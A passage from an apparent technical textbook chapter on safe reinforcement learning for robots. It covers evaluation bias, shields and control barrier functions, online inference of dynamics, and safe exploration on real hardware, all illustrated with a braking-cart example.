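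Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, studied this bias on simulated robot-arm tasks. The best of 27 scores, each from 100 episodes, was 9.8 points too high on average. Two checkpoints that had scored 48% and 53% both scored 46% in fresh episodes. Taking the last checkpoint did 5.6 to 10.0 points better than every method of choosing by score, though Yu checked this on only one series of checkpoints. Scores from fresh tests also become biased once someone uses them to choose a policy, as Kieto did when he picked the best of 13 game-playing policies on his reserved games.

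Ending a comparison as soon as the result looks good has a similar effect. In Yu's calculations, stopping a standard test at the first significant result led to worthless changes being approved 16% of the time, about three times the intended rate. Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites one called N-SCORE, which needed 598 simulated trials where a fixed-length test needed 2,000.

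### Changed conditions and rare harms

All these estimates assume that the machine will keep operating under the test conditions. For the cart, that assumption could fail if someone waxed the floor after the test. Li, Luo and colleagues report a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 real trials, then failed in all 8 trials from the same starting conditions after someone reorganized the laboratory. The Clopper–Pearson intervals for the success rate are 41% to 85% before the change and 0% to 37% after it, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. More trials in the old layout would not have revealed the problem.

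Harms can also be too rare to appear in any practical test. Bounding a failure rate at 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 episodes without a failure. These are easy to run in simulation, but one real cart making 200 stops a day would need about four years.

Simulation does little to reduce the real testing needed to show that failures are rare. Suppose a cart stops in time in 300,000 simulated runs and in 20 real runs, each paired with a simulated one. The measured correction to the simulated failure rate is zero, and so is its estimated standard error, which makes the result look exact. But 20 pairs without a disagreement are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disagreement rate of up to 14%, so the real failure rate could be that high. An adversarial search in the simulator may find a rare failure worth replaying on the real cart, but finding none would not lower this bound.

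## Inferring hidden dynamics and blocking unsafe actions in operation

No practical amount of testing before release can rule out rare failures, so some protection has to work while the machine runs. The machine can infer its hidden parameters, and a shield can check its actions.

If the braking cart has to be safe on every floor, it arrives at 3.43 m/s. If it knew the friction before each stop, it would average 4.74 m/s, 38% faster. Offline calibration can't measure the friction of a floor that someone mops an hour later.

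### What the motion reveals

Gentle braking provides no more information about friction than steady rolling does. Slowing at 1 m/s² takes a friction coefficient of only 0.10, which all three floors provide, so the cart slows identically on each. Its deceleration differs between floors only once the wheels lock. Locking them for 0.1 s before the cart reaches the mark slows it by 0.29 m/s on the slippery floor, 0.59 m/s on the middle one and 0.88 m/s on the one with the best grip.

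Suppose the cart measures this loss with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1 m/s, and the reading is 0.50 m/s. Starting from one third for each floor, Bayes' rule gives 85% for the middle floor, 15% for the slippery one and almost nothing for the third. If the cart assumed the middle floor and arrived at 4.85 m/s, it would have a 15% chance of overrunning, which exceeds a budget of 0.1. It should keep to 3.43 m/s or test for longer. Locking the wheels for 0.2 s doubles the differences in speed loss between the floors without changing the sensor's error.

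Yu and colleagues measure the value of such tests by their Fisher information, or how strongly the probability of the observed motion responds to a small change in a parameter. No unbiased estimate can have a variance below the inverse of this information. For a cart that locks its wheels for t seconds and measures the loss of speed with error σ, the standard deviation of the friction estimate is therefore at least σ/(gt), or 0.10 after 0.1 s and 0.05 after 0.2 s. Gentle braking gives zero information, however much data the cart collects.

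The method identifies the parameters that the motion can reveal and adds a reward bonus for movements that reveal them. Earlier work with such bonuses produced robots that rub a surface to estimate its friction. On simulated and real navigation and manipulation tasks, selecting the parameters this way improved performance by 35%, and suppressing the influence of the other parameters improved it by 22%.

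### Explicit estimates

The most direct design uses two networks. One estimates the physical parameters from recent motion, and the other, the policy, takes the estimates as extra inputs. Valassakis and colleagues trained UPOSI, a 2017 method of this kind, for their robot arm. Even in simulation, its estimates were off by 11 to 13% of the parameters' range. For the cart, whose friction coefficient ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, an error of 11% of the range could lead the network to estimate 0.37 when the true value is 0.30. The cart would then arrive at 3.79 m/s and stop after 2.44 m.

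UPOSI never reached the target position in simulation or on the real arm, and the researchers judged its pushing policy too dangerous for full trials. Since it had already failed in simulation, this is weak evidence about transfer. A second method, which gives stronger evidence, spends the first ten steps (one second) on probing movements and condenses the result into ten numbers for the policy. It reached the target in 97% of simulated trials and 5% of real ones. The ten numbers hardly differed between three very different sets of dynamics. Valassakis and colleagues point to the fact that different parameter values can produce the same motion, which also hampers offline calibration.

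Some methods still estimate the hidden parameters explicitly. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) trains a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, to estimate them from a short history. It feeds the estimates to both the policy and a learned simulator, so the simulated motion follows the estimated dynamics.

### Teacher and student

A policy needs only as much information about the hidden parameters as changes its actions. The teacher-student method uses this. In simulation a teacher policy trains with the true parameters as an input, and a student then learns to act like the teacher from motion history alone. Joonho Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal in this way in 2020. The best-known version is from Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, for a cheaper four-legged robot, the Unitree A1:

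1. Train the teacher by reinforcement learning. Besides the robot's state, it receives 17 numbers: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the terrain height. An encoder network compresses them into eight.
2. Train a second network, the adaptation module, to predict those eight numbers from the last 0.5 s of states and actions.
3. While the module trains, run the policy on its predictions instead of the true values. Otherwise the data would contain only good walking, and the module would not learn what stumbling looks like.
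4. On the robot, update the eight numbers ten times a second and let the policy act on the latest ones a hundred times a second.

The eight numbers have no fixed physical meaning. If a heavier load and weaker motors call for the same change of gait, they can share the same code, so the module doesn't have to tell them apart. In simulated tests with parameters slightly beyond the training ranges, this worked better than estimating the 17 numbers themselves:

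| Policy | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Receives the true parameters | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One policy for all conditions, no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical parameters | 56.5% |

The real robot carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, and walked over a foam mattress without a failure in five trials. Kumar and colleagues also wrapped its feet in plastic and had it walk across an oily sheet. In the run they plot, the eight numbers changed only after the feet had begun to slip. The robot then recovered, and it crossed successfully in 90% of runs. A walking robot can learn about friction by slipping and then recover, but that is too late for a cart that first slips on its final stop.

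In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 teachers, each for a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one recurrent student to imitate the teacher for whichever drone it was flying. The student has 2,084 parameters, few enough to run on the drones' own microcontrollers. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg, including one with a flexible frame unlike any in training. Eschmann and colleagues also switched it on in mid-air to check that it would gain control before the drone crashed, and report that it adapts within milliseconds. They add that a policy without memory has to be as cautious in critical states as the weakest drone requires, like the cart without memory on unknown floors.

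### The student that never tests its brakes

A student that copies a teacher may never learn to infer the friction. In the cart example, the teacher knows the friction, so it never tests the brakes, and neither does the student. The student therefore sees the same steady rolling before the mark on every floor and cannot tell the floors apart. If training minimizes the squared difference between the student's speed and the teacher's, the student's best choice is the average of the teacher's three speeds, 4.74 m/s. At that speed it needs 3.82 m to stop on the slippery floor, which is unsafe.

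Legged robots and drones mostly avoid this problem because each step or thrust tests the dynamics. A cart needs either a reward for testing or training that scores the student on the results of its own actions. *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026) uses the second approach. Its student infers the rickshaw's load from on-board history, and errors in that estimate made its actions differ from the teacher's and impaired the robot's balance. A second stage therefore continues reinforcement learning with the student's own estimates as input. A cart trained this way would be penalized for its overruns at 4.74 m/s and would have to slow down or learn to test. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) saves a stage by training teacher and student at the same time, but its student still learns by matching the teacher's internal encoding.

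### Shields built from a known model

Even a good estimate is sometimes wrong, and a policy can make a bad choice with a correct one. A shield checks the action itself. Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, built theirs from a finite model of everything the machine and its surroundings can do. The construction works backwards from the accidents:

1. Mark every state that violates the safety rule.
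2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.
4. In operation, block any action that could lead to a marked state.

Step 2 makes the shield act early. A cart on the slippery floor with 2 m left and a speed of 4 m/s has not overrun yet, but it needs 2.72 m to stop, so the construction marks that state too. For any remaining distance x, the marked states are those with v² > 2μgx. Below that speed, the shield does not restrict the policy. The guarantee depends on the model but not on how the policy was trained. With 2 m left, a shield built for the middle floor allows 4.85 m/s even on the slippery floor, where the cart can't stop in time from that speed.

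### Control barrier functions

Listing all states is impossible for a robot with dozens of continuous joint angles and speeds. Control engineers instead describe the safe region with a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available action satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α h,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never crosses zero. For a controller that acts at fixed intervals, the condition becomes h(next state) ≥ ρ h(state), with ρ between 0 and 1. After k steps the margin is still at least ρᵏ times its first value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this form especially natural for reinforcement learning, where the controller works in sampled time.

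The shield, usually called a safety filter here, leaves an action alone if it satisfies the condition. Otherwise it picks the closest action u that does:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the condition on h.

If the safety condition is a single linear inequality, aᵀu ≥ b, the filter can correct an unsafe action without solving an optimization program at each step. It adds (b − aᵀu_policy) a/‖a‖² to the proposed action.

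If h is the cart's remaining distance, u is its commanded speed, and α = 1 per second, the condition limits the speed in m/s to the distance in metres. With 2 m left, the filter leaves a command of 1.5 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 3 m/s to 2 m/s. Following this limit from 2 m/s requires braking at no more than 2 m/s², which is possible on every floor. With α = 2 per second, the filter would allow 4 m/s at the same point and then require braking at 8 m/s², which is possible only on the floor with the best grip. On the other two floors, the cart could not brake hard enough to follow the filter's commands, even though they satisfy the condition.

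The function h = 2μgx − v² avoids this because it includes the braking limit. Full braking keeps h constant, so some action always satisfies the condition, and the cart may drive at the full 3.43 m/s on the slippery floor. But this h depends on μ, the hidden parameter. To allow for such uncertainty, the textbook describes training an ensemble of barrier functions or predictive models and using their disagreement.

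### A shield that learns the dynamics as it goes

Kwon and colleagues combine inference with a shield. Their dynamics model is a function encoder, a set of networks g₁, …, g_k trained in advance so that weighted sums of them can reproduce many different dynamics. The predicted next state is

ŝ′ = Σᵢ bᵢ gᵢ(s, a).

The networks stay fixed in operation, and only the coefficients bᵢ change. The program fits them to the transitions observed so far by least squares, which is fast because it requires inverting only a k × k matrix.

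For the cart, one function g is enough to predict the change of speed in a 0.02 s step. It equals −9.81 × 0.02 = −0.196 m/s when the wheels are locked and 0 otherwise, so its coefficient b is the friction coefficient. If three locked steps reduce the speed by 0.05, 0.07 and 0.06 m/s, least squares gives b = 0.06/0.196 = 0.31. If the cart has never locked its wheels, g has been 0 at every step and the data don't determine b, so this method also needs a brake test.

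At each time step the system works as follows:

1. Update the coefficients from recent transitions and pass them to the policy as extra inputs.
2. If the machine is further from danger than it can move in one step, carry out the policy's action without further checks.
3. Otherwise draw several candidate actions from the policy, which chooses at random from a probability distribution.
4. Predict the next state for each candidate with the function encoder.
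5. Compute a safety score for each, namely its predicted distance from violating the limit minus a margin for prediction error.
6. Choose at random among the highest-scoring candidates with a positive score. If no candidate has one, take the candidate with the highest score.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose the program has recorded 99 prediction errors and the allowed failure probability δ is 0.02. It takes the 98th smallest error as its limit Γ. If the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, it exceeds Γ with a probability of at most 2%. The score subtracts 2Γ because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle can each be off by up to Γ. If the robot must stay 0.20 m from the obstacle and Γ is 0.03 m, a candidate with a predicted distance of 0.30 m scores 0.04 and passes, while one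 at 0.25 m scores −0.01 and fails.

Errors along a single run are not interchangeable, since each state depends on the one before. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the limit to recent errors. They start collecting errors afresh in every episode and apply no margin for the first 100 steps while they gather data. At 50 steps per second, the machine runs for two seconds without a margin, when it has the least information about its dynamics.

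### Why the bound can't promise safety

Let ε be the average probability that no action passes the check. When an action passes, the chance of a violation is at most δ. When none passes, the proof allows for a violation every time. The average cost per step is therefore at most

(1 − ε)δ + ε = δ + ε(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0, the bound is 2%, which at 50 steps per second still allows an average of one violation per second. With ε = 0.05 the bound is 6.9%, and with ε = 1 it allows a violation at every step.

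Kwon and colleagues write that guaranteeing ε = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. The cart shows how a state without a safe action can arise. Suppose its shield predicts one step of 0.02 s ahead and uses the remaining distance as its safety score. At 4 m/s on the slippery floor with 2 m to go, the cart moves 8 cm in the next step, so the shield allows every action, even speeding up. It starts blocking actions only in the last few centimetres, when nothing can stop the cart in time. Looking further ahead would help, but prediction errors accumulate and the computation takes longer, so the method typically looks one or two steps ahead. A better safety function for the cart would be 2μgx − v², with the inferred coefficient in place of μ, because the check would then fail while the cart could still brake in time. The theorem also assumes that the program draws enough candidate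 actions to find a safe one if it exists.

### The tests in Safety Gymnasium

The experiments used two simulated robots, Point and Car, in Safety Gymnasium. Each robot had four tasks: reach a goal, press a button, push an object and drive in a circle. In every training episode, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction were each multiplied by a random factor between 0.3 and 1.7. In testing, the factors were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and most tasks had two extra hazards. The shielded policy also trained with the safety term described earlier. It had to infer the dynamics, while the six competing methods received the true factors, yet it consistently had one of the best combinations of return and cost.

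| Task | Car: steps with a full check | Car: extra run time | Point: steps with a full check | Point: extra run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 18% | 28% | 16% | 13% |
| Button | 28% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Push | 26% | 39% | 8% | 45% |
| Circle | 7% | 18% | 7% | 5% |

A full check means that the program scored candidates, which is not the same as overruling the policy.

The gains were uneven. With the shield, cost rates in training stayed between 0.5% and 2.7%, although the limit was zero. On the Point robot's button task, the rate was 1.7% without a shield, between 2.0% and 2.4% with 5, 10 or 20 candidates per step, and 1.6% with 50. Each figure comes from three training runs, so some of this is noise. Kwon and colleagues also blame prediction errors, which make the safety scores unreliable. On the circle task, adding the safety term and shield to a weaker algorithm cut the rate from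 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%.

Accurate parameters weren't enough to solve the problem either. When the parameters varied and the competing methods were given the true values, total return on the Point tasks fell from 25.9 with fixed dynamics to 16.5, and total cost more than doubled. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

### Filtering in training and dropping the filter

A filter needs accurate measurements and computing time at every step, and a humanoid robot has little of either. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies a control barrier filter only during training. Each time the policy proposes an unsafe action, the simulator carries out the corrected one, and two penalties reduce the reward. The first is the amount by which the proposal violated the barrier condition. The second grows from 0 towards 1 with the distance between the proposed and corrected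 actions. If the cart proposes 3 m/s and the filter allows 2 m/s, the first penalty is 1 and the second is 0.98 (with the paper's scale of 0.5 m/s), before both are multiplied by a common weight.

They compared the variants on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter in operation | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
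| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone learned to depend on it, because the filter corrected bad proposals during training without any penalty to the policy. Without the filter, the policy did worse than one trained with no protection. A cart trained this way could propose 5.94 m/s on every approach and rely on the filter to brake. Such a policy looks safe in any test that includes the filter, so engineers should also test it without the filter in simulation, and record how often the filter intervenes when it is on.

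The penalty fixes most of this, but dropping the filter still raises the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The filter should stay on any machine that can run it reliably. The case for removing it is stronger on hardware where it would act on noisy estimates. Yang and colleagues ran their policy without a filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot steered around obstacles even when the operator's command led straight into them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high, on which a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. They give no success rates for the real robot.

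### Sudden changes and states with no way out

A machine infers the dynamics from past motion, so its estimate lags when they change. Suppose the cart has recorded 100 locked-wheel steps, the first 80 on the floor with the best grip and the last 20 on the slippery one. Least squares over all 100 steps gives μ = 0.78. Relying on that estimate, the cart would arrive at 5.53 m/s and need 5.2 m to stop. An estimate from only the most recent steps adapts faster but is noisier, and it still lags. A cart at 4.85 m/s covers 2.4 m in the 0.5 s that RMA's history spans.

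RMA handles moderate changes well, as in the simulated tests above, where the parameters changed about once a second. But Kumar and colleagues report falls after larger disturbances, such as a sudden drop on a staircase or rocks that block several legs at once, and they recommend adding a camera. The tests by Kwon and colleagues are easier in this respect because the parameters stayed fixed within each episode.

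If a wet patch starts exactly at the mark, no earlier brake test can reveal it. A cart that has measured μ = 0.9 arrives at 5.94 m/s and slides 6 m. The conformal margin widens only after predictions start to fail, which is too late to help. The extra speed is therefore safe only where the floor stays the same between the test and the stop. An engineer who can't rule out wet patches has to return to 3.43 m/s or add a sensor that detects water ahead.

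Once no safe action is left, a shield can only reduce the harm. If the cart is moving at 4.85 m/s on the slippery floor, full braking can't stop it before the 2 m line, but it slows the cart to 3.43 m/s by then, which halves its kinetic energy. The fallback in step 6 would choose full braking only if the safety score rewarded a lower speed. A score based only on distance one step ahead barely distinguishes full braking from none, because braking for 0.02 s changes the cart's position by about a millimetre.

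## Continuing to learn on the real machine without accidents

A machine that infers its hidden parameters still chooses among behaviours it learned in simulation. If the simulator leaves something out, such as the cart's brake delay, none of those behaviours may fit. Data from the real machine can correct this, but data from cautious behaviour give little information about other behaviours. If a cart always arrives at 3.43 m/s, its data don't show how far it would slide from 4 m/s. Measuring that requires arriving at 4 m/s, which risks an overrun. Safe exploration aims to learn from such trials while staying within the safety limits both during and after learning.

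### Predictions with error bars

Many methods with safety proofs use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from measurements and gives each estimate a standard deviation. Suppose the cart has made one stop, from speed v₁, and slid a distance y. Ignoring measurement noise, the estimate for another speed v is

mean = m + ρ(y − m), standard deviation = α√(1 − ρ²), with ρ = exp(−(v − v₁)² / 2ℓ²).

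Here m and α are the mean and standard deviation assumed before any test. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly a measurement loses relevance as the speed changes.

The engineer chooses m = 2 m, α = 1 m and ℓ = 1 m/s, and allows a speed only if the mean plus two standard deviations is at most 2 m. The cart is on the middle floor but has no information about that. It starts at 3.43 m/s, which is safe on all three floors, and slides 1.00 m.

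| Speed | True slide | Upper limit after one stop | Upper limit after a second stop, from 3.90 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.43 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 3.90 m/s | 1.29 m | 1.99 m | 1.29 m |
| 4.28 m/s | 1.56 m | 2.74 m | 2.00 m |
| 4.85 m/s | 2.00 m | 3.50 m | 3.16 m |

After the first stop the cart may try 3.90 m/s, and after the second 4.28 m/s. Testing at the edge of the safe set enlarges it, whereas repeating 3.43 m/s would not. The calculation does not use the formula for sliding, so the measured distances would include any brake delay.

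All of this depends on the error bars being wide enough. The formal condition is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μₙ(z) − f(z)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(z)

for every state and action z and after any number n of measurements. Here f is the true function, μₙ and σₙ are the model's mean and standard deviation, and βₙ is the multiplier, which was 2 for the cart. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, uses the multiplier

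βₙ = B + 4η√(τₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where η is the size of the measurement noise, τₙ is the most information that n measurements can carry, and B limits how irregular f can be. With B = 1, η = 0.1, τₙ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 2.2. On a real machine nobody can read off B, so the engineer has to assume it.

### When the assumptions fail

**The starting policy is unsafe.** With the 0.2 s brake delay and a slippery floor, the cart overruns on its first test, at 3.43 m/s. The error bars can't prevent this because there are no data yet.

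**The dynamics are not smooth.** Suppose the tyres overheat above 4 m/s and lose half their grip. The two stops at lower speeds don't show this loss, so the model still allows 4.28 m/s. At that speed, the cart slides 3.11 m.

**The error bars are too narrow.** With ℓ = 4 m/s instead of 1 m/s, the program would allow 5.32 m/s after a single stop, and from that speed the cart slides 2.40 m. With ℓ = 0.25 m/s, the cart would be safe but could go no faster than 3.55 m/s after the first stop. Programs usually fit ℓ to the data, which at first come only from the cautious region.

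These measurements, like any brake test, also become useless once someone mops the floor.

### ActSafe: exploring within a safe set of policies

For the cart, the fastest allowed speed is also the most informative one. On other tasks the most rewarding safe behaviour may reveal nothing new, and a learner that pursues only reward may never reach the best policy. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, therefore separate exploration from reward:

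1. Fit a Gaussian process that predicts the next state, and keep every version of the dynamics that lies within its error bars.
2. Count a policy as safe if its expected cost is within the budget even under the worst of these versions.
3. Among the safe policies, run the one expected to pass through the states and actions with the largest uncertainty, then update the model.
4. After a fixed number of episodes, switch to the safe policy with the highest return.

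They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the method runs has an expected cost within the budget. They also prove that the final policy is close to the best one that such gradual expansion can reach. The number of exploration episodes in the proof grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

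In ten exploration episodes on each of two small simulated tasks, a swinging pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe never violated the safety limits. The same algorithm without pessimism about the model did violate them, though it ended with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, As, Sukhija and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. This version starts with 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety doesn't count. These steps stand in for a supervised period in a controlled setting, but on a real machine they could cause real accidents. After that phase, this version broke the limits much less than earlier methods, but still did so sometimes.

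### A shield that keeps a way back

Goodall's method lets the learner explore freely and relies on a shield to prevent accidents. The engineer supplies a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. For the cart, the backup is full braking and the invariant set is all states in which the cart is stopped before the line. Before each action, the program uses the Gaussian process to predict a region of likely states for each step if the machine took the learned policy's action once and then followed the backup for N steps. The learned policy keeps control if all the regions avoid unsafe states and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup takes over.

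Suppose we estimate from data that the cart's friction coefficient μ is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and we set the shield's allowed failure probability to 1 in 10,000 per step, which corresponds to a margin of 3.72 standard deviations. The shield then plans for μ = 0.41, and with 2 m left it allows about 4.03 m/s. After further braking data reduce the standard deviation to 0.01, it allows 4.70 m/s. Because the shield checks that the cart can stop completely, it intervenes earlier than one that looks only one step ahead.

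The guarantee adds up the failure probability allowed at each step. If that is 1 in 10,000, the chance of ever leaving the safe set over 200 steps is at most 2%, provided that the backup and its invariant set are correct, the error bars hold, and the predicted states are close to normally distributed. In one obstacle task, the predicted states failed a normality test at every prediction from the twelfth step on. The proof also sizes the regions using the one-dimensional normal distribution, but in four dimensions a region of that size contains the state with a probability of 99.2%, not 99.99%. Leaving the region is not in itself an accident, but the proof as stated does not establish the 2% bound.

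In simulation the shield did better than this theory requires. At the end of training it had no violations in five runs on each of ten tasks. Two standard methods that only limit expected cost often earned more reward but broke the safety limits, in some tasks in every episode. The shield did allow violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data, which is when a real machine would be at risk. The learned policy also remained unsafe without the shield. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the invariant set around the standing position was so small that the shield intervened at every step, and the robot stayed upright but never hopped.

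### Starting from a simulator-trained policy

A cautious policy from the simulator can be both the safe starting point and the backup. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses one this way in an algorithm called SOOPER. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 2, the learner continues if the estimate is 2.5, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 3.4. The estimate includes a penalty for disagreement among learned models, just as SPiDR's cost includes one for disagreement among simulators.

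The learner trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The learner then receives a low estimate of the return that policy would still have earned, so it gains only by finding something better that is also safe. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that the average gap in return from the best safe policy shrinks over episodes. The proof requires a starting policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics considered possible, and the real dynamics must be among them, which can fail if the model omits a brake delay.

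SOOPER was tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. The starting policy came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the starting policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. This is the strongest hardware evidence for safe exploration among these methods, but it covers only one small car on one task. A limit on average cost also does not rule out a crash.

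*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers limits on the probability of a violation, and reports deployments on humanoid and flying robots. If the first policy is safe, the bound holds throughout training. If it isn't, the violation shrinks towards the bound. The practical version of the method does not meet all the assumptions of the theorem behind these results.

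Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, limit how much of the policy can change. They freeze the simulator-trained network and learn only a small correction to each layer, a matrix of rank 1, which leaves about 1% of the usual parameters to train. A recovery policy takes over when the robot tilts too far. In adapting a four-legged Unitree Go2 to a jump, this raised the average reward from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes on the real robot, while retraining the whole network with the same protection stalled near −15. The average number of failures per training run was:

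| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, no protection | 14.25 | 69 |
| Whole network with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 correction with recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

The paper does not specify whether these failures happened on the robot or in a second simulator, and it reports 27 in the text but 17.5 in the table. The method has no safety proof. The engineers had to define the safe region by hand because a region learned in simulation did not match the real robot.

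### When only the exploration transfers

Some simulators are too inaccurate to produce a working policy. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* that such simulators can still be useful, because collecting informative data takes less precision than solving the task. For example, an arm that pushes a puck in the wrong direction still produces data about how pucks slide.

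Researchers trained 15 policies in simulation to push a puck to the edge of a table, with an extra reward for behaving differently from one another. These policies then collected data on a real Franka arm, and a separate policy learned the task from that data. It succeeded in all six runs, while the usual approach of continuing to train the best simulated policy on its own real data failed in all six.

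The theory explains the difference with an example resembling a combination lock. Each step offers two actions, and only a policy that chooses the correct action every time reveals that the real lock gives a higher reward than the simulated one. With 20 steps, random choices reach the last step correctly about once in 500,000 episodes. The policy that performs best in the simulator chooses the wrong action, so it doesn't reach the last step either. A policy trained to visit every part of the simulated lock reaches it immediately.

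The theorem requires the simulator's largest error, measured as in the simulation lemma, to satisfy

ε_sim ≤ λ / (64 d H A³),

where H is the number of steps, A the number of actions, d the number of features that describe the dynamics, and λ measures how easily policies can reach all of those features in the simulator. For the 20-step lock this is about 0.000006. At that accuracy, direct transfer already loses at most 2H²ε_sim, or 0.005, when each step can earn up to 1. The proof therefore mainly covers the last fraction of performance, or tasks with very rare rewards. The puck experiment is better evidence that a clearly wrong simulator can guide exploration.

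Neither the theorem nor the experiment addresses safety, and there is no cost limit. The method has to add random actions because the simulated exploration policies alone may never try the action that matters, as Wagenmaker and colleagues prove. Random actions are acceptable for a puck that someone can put back on the table, but a cart that tries random speeds will overrun. Shielding the exploration would block some of the random actions that the proof relies on.

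### The cost compared with zero-shot transfer

In zero-shot transfer, the policy explores in simulation, where falls do no damage. As and colleagues trained SPiDR's walking policies for 200 million steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At 50 steps per second, a single real robot would need 46 days to collect the same experience. Real trials are then needed only to set the penalty and test the policy.

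Methods that continue learning on the machine need far less experience than training from scratch, but they still take up time on the machine. Learning the jump took an hour, and the puck task took about 90 minutes after three hours of simulation. Daneshmand and colleagues cite earlier work on walking that needed about 115 minutes per task. Training on the machine also brings back, on a smaller scale, the falls, wear and supervision that engineers avoid by training in simulation. SOOPER's theory assumes a reset after every episode, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem. Both the race car and the Go2 relied on motion-capture cameras, which a warehouse is unlikely to have.

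The result may also apply to only one machine. Training 50 carts for 90 minutes each would take 75 hours of supervised driving, and a cart whose brakes were replaced would need testing again. The effort is worthwhile where caution greatly reduces performance and conditions stay stable. On the middle floor, the cart could eventually approach 4.85 m/s, 41% faster than its starting speed, for as long as the floor stayed the same.
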